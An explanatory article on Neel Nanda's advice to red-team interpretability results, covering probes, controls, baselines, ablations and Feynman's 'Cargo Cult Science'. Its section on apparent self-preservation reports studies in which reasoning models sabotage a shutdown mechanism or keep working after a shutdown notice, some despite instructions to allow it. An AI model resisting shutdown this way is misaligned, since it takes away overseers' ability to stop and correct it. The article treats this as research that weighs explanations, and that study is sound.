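# Red-teaming your own interpretability results: Neel Nanda's advice on truth-seeking

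## The advice and where it comes from

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises researchers to treat every result of their own as false until they have tried hard to break it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Nanda calls the attempt to break a result red-teaming, which means looking for a bug, confound or other explanation that would make the finding false. (A confound is a factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the result by itself.) Red-teaming is part of a wider habit he calls truth-seeking, which means actively resisting one's own bias throughout a project.

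### What an interpretability result is

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations, and an interpretability result is a claim about what some of them stand for or do.

Nanda described one such result in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Researchers had trained a network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a written list of the moves so far. To find out whether the network's activations represented the board, they used probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property of the input from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Linear probes for "this square is black" failed, but more complicated,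 nonlinear probes succeeded. The natural interpretation was that the network tracked the board but stored it in some unusual form.

Nanda found a simpler account. The network predicts moves for both sides, and its activations record whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let *m* be +1 for a piece of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let *s* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the piece, with +1 for black, is then *c* = *m* × *s*. A linear probe can pick up *m* but can't compute *c* from it, because it can only add and *c* requires multiplication. With pieces labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", the board was represented linearly, as most people in the field would have expected. The first team's measurements were correct, and the odd result came from their choice of labels. Nanda's account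 was an alternative explanation, which is a different and often dull account that predicts the same observations as the favoured hypothesis.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may never use it, and choosing different labels doesn't fix this. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself. Nanda gives the example of someone who attaches GPT-3 to a very weak language model and then concludes that the weak model can tell nouns from verbs. Researchers therefore also intervene on the network. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and check whether the prediction changes. For example, they might copy activations from one Othello game into a game that differs by a single move. In an ablation, they remove a part and measure what changes. The part may belong to the model, such as a single neuron, or to the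 researcher's method, such as one step of a training recipe.

Researchers can also interfere with a model by adding a steering vector, a direction that changes the model's behaviour, to its activations. In an exercise Nanda gives newcomers, they make one by having a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, running both sets through a small model, and subtracting the average activations on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. Adding the difference back while the small model writes should make its text happier, and a second model can rate whether it does. A control repeats the experiment without the supposed cause, for instance with a random vector of the same length, and the effect should disappear. A baseline is the score of a simpler or standard method on the same task, here perhaps telling the model to sound happy.

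Single neurons are often poor units of study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Nanda described a kind of neuron that responds to Barack Obama, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and list variables in Python code. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept.

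Any of these tools can produce an interpretability illusion, a result that looks like a discovery about the model but comes from the method or the data. Nanda lists spotting subtle illusions among the skills that researchers learn slowly.

### How Nanda has put it since 2023

Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge and came to the field through a job at Anthropic. According to his website, he worked there under Chris Olah, one of its founders. When the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him that February, he was working independently and about to join DeepMind. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, lists him on his mentor page (*Neel Nanda*) as a senior research scientist with about 50 alumni. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he was still at Google DeepMind in October 2026, when he publicly disputed a claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire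 that most neurons are readable after all.

In the Inside View interview, Nanda described three modes of research. In the first, he has a guess about what a network is doing and keeps running experiments that ought to succeed if the guess is right. In the second, he has no idea where to start, so he plots things and follows his curiosity; he thought most of his biggest insights had come this way. The third is red-teaming: the experiments go so well that he begins to worry about wishful thinking, so he designs new ones to show that the truth is more complicated. The interviewer summed this up as looking for counterexamples because you think you are wrong, and Nanda corrected him: "I think I'm right, but I'm insecure about it." The correction matters because someone who already doubts a result hardly needs advice to test it.

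By April 2025 Nanda had supervised more than twenty papers and had made red-teaming part of a written method. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and boiling the findings down for other people. He says the mark of a good researcher is a deep commitment to scepticism about their own results. Much of the red-teaming happens in the last stage, because the results must then convince readers, who are more sceptical than the author and have not seen the scraps of evidence the author picked up along the way.

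A day later, Nanda (2025) published a second post, *My Research Process*, which lists truth-seeking first among the mindsets he wants, alongside prioritisation and moving fast. He says truth-seeking requires different things at each stage of research. During exploration, people usually fail by having too little imagination. They get attached to one or two ideas when they should put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". Believing something false for a few days does little harm at this stage, provided they keep trying to disprove it. He also warns that a researcher too sceptical to follow up an unproven hunch will never design a good experiment about it. Once researchers have a definite hypothesis, they should ask whether each observation was more likely under that hypothesis or a rival one, not just whether their favoured hypothesis predicted it.

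In his May 2025 post *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Neel Nanda told authors to "aggressively red-team" their experimental evidence so that they could resist elegant but false narratives when writing up their results.

He also selects for this habit. In his August 2025 call for MATS applicants, he asked each of them to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and listed truth-seeking and scepticism among the qualities he values. In his ideal application, the applicant states a hypothesis and then gathers evidence for and against it. About 32 people were to enter the first phase, and about eight of them were to continue to the second.

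His bluntest wording, "Red-team your results relentlessly," is in a guide for newcomers that he updated in September 2025. He suggests imagining an obnoxious sceptic who rejects every argument, and asking what evidence would leave that person no grounds for objecting. He adds that a shallow case may be enough for an unimportant side claim, or one that was very plausible to begin with. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he urged researchers to ground their work in proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly.

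### His reasons

The first reason is that, according to Nanda, many research insights will be false by default because networks are complicated and researchers have biases. A researcher who takes no extra steps to catch the false ones will publish some of them.

The second is that researchers can't tell when they have too little scepticism, because in Nanda's account it feels just like doing research. That makes it hard to fix by simply resolving to be more sceptical, which he reports does not work well in practice. He wants checks to be a fixed part of the work, so that they happen whether or not anyone has doubts.

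His third reason is that an exciting result is more likely than an ordinary one to be false, because most true results are not exciting, while a fair number of false ones are. Suppose, in an invented example, that 5 of 100 true results and 20 of 100 false results look exciting. Then 20 of the 25 exciting results are false (80%), compared with 80 of the 175 dull ones (about 46%). This depends entirely on false results looking exciting more often than true ones. If the two rates were equal, whether a result was exciting would have no bearing on whether it was true. Nanda has not measured either rate, but there is some reason to expect them to differ, because a bug can produce an effect of any size, whereas a real effect is only as large as the network makes it.

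In the April 2025 post on mindsets, Nanda guessed that half of all papers, if not more, are "basically useless" because their authors were not sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation for the observations that the authors did not test.

The figure is the personal estimate of one experienced reader and supervisor. He gives no sample of papers and no rule for deciding which ones count as useless. Calling a paper useless also doesn't mean its conclusion is false. A paper that doesn't test the boring explanation may still be right, but its readers have no good way to tell.

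### Feynman's address

Richard Feynman gave the best-known version of the idea half a century earlier, in his Caltech commencement address *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974). He described South Sea islanders who had seen military aircraft land with goods during the war and wanted the planes to return. They built runways, lit fires along them and sat a man with wooden headphones in a hut. They reproduced the form perfectly, but no planes came. Feynman thought a good deal of research similarly followed the outward procedure of science but lacked something essential. Nanda's 2025 posts on research do not mention Feynman, so they share the idea with him, but no influence is documented.

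Feynman told the graduates that what was missing was a kind of honesty that goes well beyond not lying. Its first principle was not to fool yourself, and "you are the easiest person to fool." Experimenters should therefore report everything that might make their experiment invalid, including other causes that could explain the result, as well as the explanations they ruled out and how they did so. He wanted a theory to get something right beyond the facts that had suggested it. He also said that scientists who set out to test a theory should decide to publish the result whichever way it comes out.

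Nanda likewise urges people to publish negative results and discuss their limitations, and he argues that doing so is also in their own interest. He says that experienced researchers spot exaggeration easily and that he has had only positive feedback on his own negative results. Feynman was less sure that honesty would be rewarded. He ended by wishing the graduates the luck to work somewhere that would not press them to give it up for funding or position.

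Feynman's address also contains an example of the invisible bias that worries Nanda. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later measurements rose gradually toward the right value, each a little higher than the last. According to Feynman, physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number near his did not look so hard. Extra suspicion of exciting findings would not have exposed the error, because none of these results was exciting. Only the broader rule of trying to break every result covers numbers that match expectations.

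The most useful part of the address for an experimenter is the story of the rats. In 1937, as Feynman told it, a man named Young built a long corridor with doors along both sides. Rats came in through the doors on one side, and the food was behind a door on the other. Young wanted to teach them to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they went to the door where the food had been the time before. The corridor was uniform, so the rats must have been using some cue to recognize that door.

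Young painted the doors to make their surfaces exactly alike, but the rats could still tell the doors apart. He used chemicals to change the smell after each run, in case they were smelling the food, and covered the corridor so that they could not see the lights and layout of the laboratory, but neither change stopped them. Finally he worked out that they were going by the sound of the floor under their feet, and he set the corridor in sand. This fooled them, and they had to learn the third door. If he relaxed any one of the conditions, the rats found the old door again.

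Each of those cues was a confound that could have ruined an experiment on what rats learn. Young's first three guesses were reasonable but insufficient, as Nanda's warning about the explanation nobody has thought of yet would suggest. Young kept going after he had dealt with the obvious cues, and stopped only when the rats' behaviour changed. Feynman called the work first-rate because it uncovered the clues the rat really uses, rather than the ones the experimenter has in mind. A researcher who probes a network also has to tell these apart. Feynman complained that later rat experimenters never referred to Young and went on as before, because they thought he had discovered nothing about rats.

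Feynman once gave similar advice to a psychology student at Cornell who wanted to see whether rats that did A under circumstances X would still do A under circumstances Y. He told her to first repeat the experiment under X in her own laboratory, because otherwise she could not know that a difference came from the change to Y. Her professor refused to let her because someone had already done that experiment.

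### Carlini's version

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, advises researchers in *How to win a best paper award* (2026) to run multiple trials and control for confounders. If a sceptical reader might ask a question about the set-up, he recommends running the experiment that answers it before anyone asks. He writes that he has more than once spent several hours just to turn a "sometimes" into a "usually".

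He is more explicit than Nanda about where to stop. He thinks a paper should advance one idea and leave no obvious gaps, but that an author who runs every conceivable experiment around that idea will never finish and will lose the reader. He also advises starting with the part of the project most likely to fail, since authors learn nothing about whether the idea is good by working on the parts they already know how to do.

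Carlini also adds that whole fields can fool themselves. This happens when an influential early paper gets something critical wrong in its method or evaluation, and everyone after it copies the choice because it has become standard practice. A researcher who red-teams only their own steps will not notice an error that came with the standard set-up. Carlini saw an example in 2017, when Anish Athalye asked him to break a paper Athalye was preparing for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Carlini broke it, and the two then found that a more general form of the attack also broke other papers at the conference.

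Carlini once drafted a paper on how to test whether a model resists such attacks. He wanted to tell readers that almost everyone gets this wrong and that they probably will too. He didn't open with this because he expected each reader to think "well, not me". Instead, he presented a lot of evidence and hoped readers would reach the conclusion themselves. Nanda faces the same obstacle when he tells people that too little scepticism feels like ordinary research. Nearly everyone will agree, but few will apply the warning to their own recent results.

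## Finding the ways a result could be false

Nanda divides a project into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Ideation is choosing a problem, so there are no results to attack until exploration. From then on, the kind of doubt he recommends changes as the project advances.

### What to doubt at each stage

In exploration, the researcher runs quick experiments, plots the results and reads the model's outputs, solely to gain information. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda observes that junior researchers often get stuck at this stage because they think they should already have a clear hypothesis. When they find a plausible one, they are tempted to start proving it at once. He wants them to explore a little longer, look for anomalies the hypothesis leaves unexplained, and ask what else could produce the same observations. A researcher might assign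 a 20% probability to their favourite hypothesis, 15% to a less interesting one, and the remaining 65% to explanations nobody has thought of yet.

Nanda finds that novices often overlook the dullest explanations for a result. Suppose someone removes part of a model's first layer and the model can no longer answer a certain prompt. They may build a theory about that prompt when the same removal would ruin the answer to any prompt. They could check this in minutes by trying a few unrelated prompts.

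The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write a hypothesis down and say what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is whether chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. During exploration he is happy to study a single prompt in depth, but at this stage he wants quantitative evidence, and any case studies should use randomly chosen cases. A single trustworthy example can still prove that something happens at least once. The researcher should also design an experiment to test each doubt about the hypothesis.

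During distillation, the researcher reduces the project to a few claims and the evidence for them. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends one to three claims, ideally with one to three key experiments each. The researcher then asks whether a claim could be false even if all the evidence for it is correct, as happened with the first Othello probes. Nanda also advises researchers to check all the experiments worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, and to rebuild the critical ones in a different way if possible.

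Writing often exposes a missing experiment, which is one reason to start writing early. Nanda typically has his students begin a month before a conference deadline. If the evidence turns out not to support their claim, they return to the understanding stage or even to exploration, which he regards as normal. By then they know the problem better and can often design a more decisive experiment than their first ones.

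### Prompts for producing doubts

Before testing a hypothesis, Nanda sets a timer for five minutes and lists the ways it could be false. He also suggests spending the five minutes on other explanations for the observations, or writing the best possible case for the hypothesis and noticing where the argument feels weak. Looking for other explanations can turn up cases where the code works perfectly, which a list of ways to be wrong may miss because it tends to contain bugs and noise.

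Once the case for a result is finished, Nanda suggests asking, "Assume you've made a mistake—what is that mistake?" Assuming there is a mistake makes you look for the most likely place, whereas if you only ask whether there is one, you can answer no and carry on. To choose where to look, he suggests asking of each experiment how surprised you would be if a bug, noise or a misunderstanding had produced the whole result. The experiments where this would surprise you least need checking first.

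Imagining an obnoxious sceptic helps a researcher check whether an experiment leaves room for excuses, but the researcher still has to think of all the sceptic's arguments. A colleague, especially an experienced one, may think of something the researcher would not. Nanda says one of the main ways a mentor helps is by spotting flaws that a student is too close to the work to see.

He also suggests asking a language model for criticism. Models tend to try to please the person asking, so he tells the model that a friend wrote the work and wants brutal feedback, which makes harsh criticism the way to please him. In September 2025 he thought this probably wouldn't work for red-teaming an argument, but was easy enough to be worth trying.

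Nanda bases all these prompts on his experience as a supervisor and gives no count of how many errors each one catches. He recommends practising by red-teaming other people's papers and, ideally, running the experiments that might expose a flaw.

### What makes an experiment decisive

A doubt is only useful if it can be settled by an experiment whose outcome would depend on which hypothesis is true. To design one, Nanda imagines a world where a hypothesis is true, works out what else would have to happen, and looks for a consequence he can test.

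Suppose a linear probe can identify the topic of a request from the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn. This could be because the model stores a summary at the marker, or because the activations at every late position in the text contain some information about the topic. Running the same probe on the words just before the marker helps distinguish these explanations, since we would expect it to do much better at the marker only if the marker has a special role.

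Even if the marker passes, the model might not use the information. To check, the researcher copies the marker's activations from a request about chess into a run on a request about cooking. If the reply turns to chess, the model was using those activations. If the reply stays on cooking, the result is ambiguous, because the model can still get the topic from the user's original words. A negative result would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the marker if the researcher also stopped the reply from drawing on those words directly.

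The value of separating hypotheses can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the test, *t* the chance that a true claim passes, and *f* the chance that a false one passes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a claim is true once it has passed:

*P*(true | pass) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 striking claims, 10% are true. A test passes 90% of the true claims, but also 30% of the false ones, because a confound can produce the same result. So 90 true claims and 270 false ones pass, and a claim that passes is only 25% likely to be true. If a better control cuts the pass rate for false claims to 5%, 45 false claims pass alongside the 90 true ones, and a claim that passes is 67% likely to be true.

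Making the original test more sensitive would have helped very little, because even if every true claim passed, a pass would raise belief to just 27%. Passing the original test twice would raise it to 50% if the errors were independent, but the second pass would add nothing if the same confound caused both. This is why Nanda values qualitatively different lines of evidence. To judge whether two experiments differ, he asks how well you could predict the second result from the first.

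He thinks putting explicit numbers on everything is generally overkill. The numbers would also be rough, since *f* depends partly on explanations the researcher hasn't thought of.

### Apparent self-preservation in language models

In July 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. They gave language models simple maths problems and, partway through, a notice that the computer would be shut down. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs when they were instructed to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models had some drive to survive.

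In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown for a duller reason than self-preservation, namely that its instructions were ambiguous. They first read the reasoning the model wrote out before acting. When it had been warned to allow a shutdown but didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the maths task or saving its progress. The user had given it two incompatible instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. If this ambiguity caused the resistance, ranking the instructions should end it, whereas a model with a strong survival drive should keep resisting, especially if shutdown meant permanent deletion.

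In their version, the model requested problems one at a time. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make that request immediately and lose the chance to submit its answers. The researchers counted everything else as non-compliance, even a brief look through the files. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so a 7% compliance rate here doesn't mean the model sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time.

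| Instructions and timing | Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance (1,000 episodes each) |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

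The OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode under the last three conditions, with 500 episodes for each model and condition.

These results count heavily against a strong survival drive but much less against a mild one, since a model with a slight preference for staying on might also follow a clear instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the environment has too many confounds to provide good evidence of self-preservation, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

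Some of Palisade's own results fit the dull explanation less well. After readers suggested that conflicting instructions were to blame, Schlatter and colleagues tried four clearer prompts. The most emphatic gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but often persisted. The model codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of tests even when told to allow it with the task unfinished. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than the prompts they had written themselves. They took this as further evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording.

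Palisade also told models that they would never run again after the shutdown, and resistance rose substantially in every model tested. That rise would be expected from a survival motive but not from unclear instructions alone, although Palisade thought the models probably recognised the scenario as fiction.

Palisade researchers replied to the DeepMind study that they had never attributed the behaviour to an overall survival motive, and that they too thought a drive to complete the task explained much of it. But they disputed that clear instructions had settled the matter, because some of the models they tried still resisted shutdown under the wording that worked for DeepMind. They also pointed out that there are so many possible prompts that a determined search will find one that removes almost any particular behaviour. The same reasoning applies to finding a worrying behaviour, so it matters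 how hard a team searched before it found one. One of Palisade's researchers said the shutdown result came from roughly the second thing they tried.

A reader of Palisade's post proposed a more specific explanation. Companies train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, and the models may keep acting as if a hidden grader will score them. The reader wrote a prompt that awarded points for the shutdown once a notice arrived. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once in 100. Adding a line like Palisade's "never run again" warning barely changed the results. The reader had adjusted the prompt using o4-mini and codex-mini but not o3, so the o3 result is the best test of the three.

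In a small replication for BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week research sprint in December 2025 ran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. So the fix also works in Palisade's environment and under Palisade's measure, at least for one model. But the participant changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the wording of the questions together, so we can't tell which change mattered. And a true resistance rate of up to about 3% could still have produced no cases in 100 runs.

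A commenter on the DeepMind post also questioned what the study was supposed to explain, arguing that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is already doing the worrying thing, because staying on helps with almost any goal. One author replied that resisting shutdown because it would stop the current task is different from seeking self-preservation whatever the task. The author saw no evidence here of general self-preservation and thought task-driven resistance was much easier to control, since instructions could set the priorities. The commenter thought the risk was much the same if models rediscovered the value of staying on each time they received a goal. More runs of this experiment wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because both sides expect the resistance Palisade saw and expect clear instructions to reduce it.

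### When to stop

Nanda's standard for exciting results is to keep trying to disprove them until you run out of ideas. This can still miss explanations nobody has thought of, and he has no test for those. He advises thinking hard, asking other people, and then sometimes moving on after a reasonable effort, accepting that you may have missed something.

Nanda accepts shallow cases for minor claims and for plausible ones. The invented numbers above show why plausibility matters. Passing the weak test, which 30% of false claims also pass, raised a claim with a 10% prior to only 25%, but it would raise a claim with an 80% prior to 92%. Whether the remaining 8% chance of being wrong matters depends on how important the claim is.

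Checking results takes time, which conflicts somewhat with Nanda's advice to move fast, but he also wants researchers to find out quickly when an idea is doomed. A crude experiment can help with that even if passing it proves little. In the same example, a claim that fails the weak test has less than a 2% chance of being true, so it makes sense to run that quick test first and save the slower control for claims that pass. Before any experiment that will take more than half an hour, Nanda suggests pausing to ask whether something faster would teach as much.

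The conflict between speed and care is sharper at the end of a project, when rebuilding a key experiment takes time and may only confirm what the researcher already believes. Nanda still recommends rebuilding the experiments behind critical results, especially when a language model wrote most of the code. He admits that the balance is hard to strike and advises people to experiment with their own pace. A sloppy researcher may also spend more time fixing bugs than they saved by rushing.

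The self-preservation study also illustrates Nanda's warning against being too skeptical during exploration. The idea that unclear instructions might explain the model's behavior came to Rajamanoharan and Nanda from its written reasoning, which is not a reliable guide to why a model acts. If they had dismissed the idea for that reason, they would not have designed the prompts that tested it.

When an experiment to settle a remaining doubt would take too much work, the researcher can make a smaller claim. Nanda distinguishes between claiming that something happens at least once, that it happens generally, and that there is suggestive evidence for it, and each claim needs a different amount of support. Palisade found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, which is ample evidence that it sometimes does so, but a claim about why would need much more evidence.

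## Testing a result with controls, baselines, ablations and statistics

### A probe that seems to detect false statements

Suppose a researcher runs statements on a few topics, half of them true and half false, through a language model. A linear probe trained on the activations for some of the statements classifies 1,000 others as true or false with 91% accuracy. The researcher wants to claim that the model represents truth. Guessing would score 50%, and chance moves a score on 1,000 statements by only a point or two. Luck therefore can't explain the result, but something other than a representation of truth might.

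A classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in a statement scores 88%. It has no access to the model, so the true and false statements must differ in vocabulary. Perhaps the false ones use "always" and "never" more often. Vocabulary could therefore explain all but three points of the probe's accuracy, though this doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary.

The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, and it scores 80%. The copy's random weights encode no facts, but its activations still differ from word to word, so a probe can use them to tell which words are present. The trained network's 11-point lead shows that training contributed something. But training may only have made the words easier to detect, since word counts alone are enough to score 88%.

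The original probe scores 62% on new topics, so it isn't a general detector of falsehood, but the score is too far above 50% to be luck. Something carries over, either a weak trace of truth or a few telltale words that occur in every topic. Running the word-count classifier on the new topics would help show which. If it also scored 62%, words alone could explain the probe's score.

The results still show that a linear probe can separate these true and false statements on familiar topics, and that a little of what it learned transfers to other topics. The model might still represent truth, but showing that would take better data, such as "Paris is north of Rome" paired with "Rome is north of Paris", which word counts can't tell apart because both sentences contain the same words.

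Both problems occur in real data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) scored classifiers by how often they rank a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. One SAE unit scored 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset ended more often in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another unit scored 0.99 at detecting "living room" in English sentences, but when the researchers translated the prompts into French, it didn't respond to the French phrase at all and its score fell to 0.64.

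### Shuffled labels and removed directions

To test the procedure itself, the researcher can repeat it with a random label for each statement. The probe should score about 50% on the test statements. A much higher score means the procedure has a flaw, such as copies of test statements in the training set. A probe with several thousand weights can memorise random labels for a thousand statements, so it can score well on test statements that it saw in training.

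People often shuffle the labels too late. Say the researcher had tried the probe at 40 layers, with only 100 test statements, and kept the best layer. With random labels, the best of 40 independent tries would average about 61% accuracy. Shuffling the labels only at the chosen layer would miss the advantage gained by choosing the best layer, so the shuffled run has to repeat the layer search. Even a perfect result on this test can't show whether the probe relies on vocabulary, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and words.

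None of these tests shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. For that, the researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations and ask the model which statements are true. If *h* is the activations and *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

Suppose a change along the probe's direction lowers the model's own accuracy from 85% to 70%. If random changes of the same size also lower it to 70%, the drop is not strong evidence that the model uses that direction, because any disturbance of that size would have caused it. If the random changes lower it only to 84%, the model does depend on something along the probe's direction, though that could still be vocabulary.

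To compare the probe's direction with random ones, the researcher should move the activations along each of many random directions by the same distance that removing the probe's direction moved them. Among thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually holds a tiny share of the activations, so just removing it changes almost nothing and makes the probe's direction look special.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) include such matched changes among the controls for interventions. They also warn that a network with redundant pathways can work without a feature it normally uses, so seeing no drop after removing a feature is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. An SAE also reproduces activations imperfectly, so unless the researcher adds the reconstruction error back in, the measured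 effect of an edit made through the SAE includes the effect of that error.

### Controls: networks that have learned nothing

The invented 80% has a real counterpart in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 units from each SAE. A language model described what each unit responds to, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activate the unit. Researchers commonly treat a high score on such tests as a sign that an SAE has found real concepts.

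The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues found one measure that separated them. Units from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, whereas units from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A unit that responds to a single word is easy to describe, which may be why the random networks scored so well.

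The experiment also shows how a weak control can mislead. Another condition kept the trained network but replaced the numbers representing each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Scores dropped to near chance. If this had been the only control, the SAEs would have passed easily, but only because the noise removes all consistent information about the text. A random network that represents each word with the same numbers every time is a much stricter control.

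The finding is stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture something in trained networks that random ones lack. Earlier work also found a clear difference between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and chess models, so the overlap isn't universal.

### Baselines: SAEs against simple probes

Beating a control shows that a method finds something, but a practitioner also wants to know whether it finds more than the obvious alternative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with Nanda as senior author, examined this question for probes. Researchers hoped that a few meaningful SAE units might make better inputs than thousands of raw activations, especially when training data are scarce or faulty. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset.

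Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets and five standard kinds of classifier, with ten settings for each. For every dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of good data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes had no overall advantage with small training sets, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

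The first probes used only the last token of each text (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers let the SAE probes use the whole text, those probes beat the baseline far more often, until the baseline could use the whole text too.

| What the SAE probe could use | What the baseline could use | Datasets where the SAE probe did better |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
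| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whole text or last token | Whole text or last token | 8.7% |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs at first fooled the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, who had wanted SAEs to win. The advantage disappeared when they worked hard on the baseline. At one point SAEs seemed to be better on some very noisy datasets, but only because Subhash and Josh had picked the best method by its test score. When they had to choose in advance using validation data, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better.

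Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on the more practical task of detecting harmful requests. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on a different mix that included unfamiliar ways of disguising a request. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new mix. A probe on one SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 units fit it but did clearly worse on the new prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

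Their SAEs did help expose formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. They note that this was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on the formatting.

A reader of Subhash and Josh's post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose to the baselines in this kind of comparison. The researchers had used one layer for every task, chosen because the baselines did best there on average. When that layer contains no clean version of a concept, a flexible baseline can still combine many weak clues. Someone who replied accepted the point about layers but doubted that it would make much difference. They also agreed that the results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover unexpected features.

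### Why the baseline needs equal effort

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* warns that researchers naturally put more work into a new technique than into a boring competitor. Suppose two equally good methods have scores that vary from one setting to another with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries 20 settings of the new method and reports the best, but runs the old method once, will on average find the new one 3.7 points ahead. That lead is either noise or a real gain from better settings that the old method could have had too.

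Too little tuning can also hurt the new method. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, SAEs were worse than simple baselines at steering a model to bring a given concept into its answers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, noted that the benchmark had used the same steering strength for every SAE unit. They tuned the strength for each unit and used labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to choose units and name their concepts. On several of the forums, SAEs then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting the model.

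However, the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the new ones were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their study shows that the earlier test underestimated SAEs, but it doesn't establish whether SAEs match LoRA when both are given the same concepts and labels.

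By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues were advising researchers to start with a well-tuned probe if they know what they want to predict, and to try directions taken straight from the model's activations if they want to steer it. They thought SAEs were more compelling for discovery, or when the same units were used to answer many questions. In one comparison they cite, on controlling which language a model writes in, a direction of this kind scored 84.5 and its SAE equivalent scored 42.3. They note that the two used different layers, which may explain some of the gap. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects that it is being evaluated, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

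### Ablating a method

When a new method makes three changes to standard practice, comparing it with the old method can't show which change mattered. Nanda recommends removing one change at a time. Similarly, when researchers have an explanation for why an ingredient helps, they can test it by replacing the ingredient with something meaningless and seeing whether the method still works.

RMU is a method for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. It trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its activations towards a chosen vector, while activations on harmless text stay close to their old values. The vector was supposed to be meaningful, but a random one could take its place. A test of overall performance would never have exposed this mistake, because the method could still suppress the knowledge even though the explanation of why it worked was wrong.

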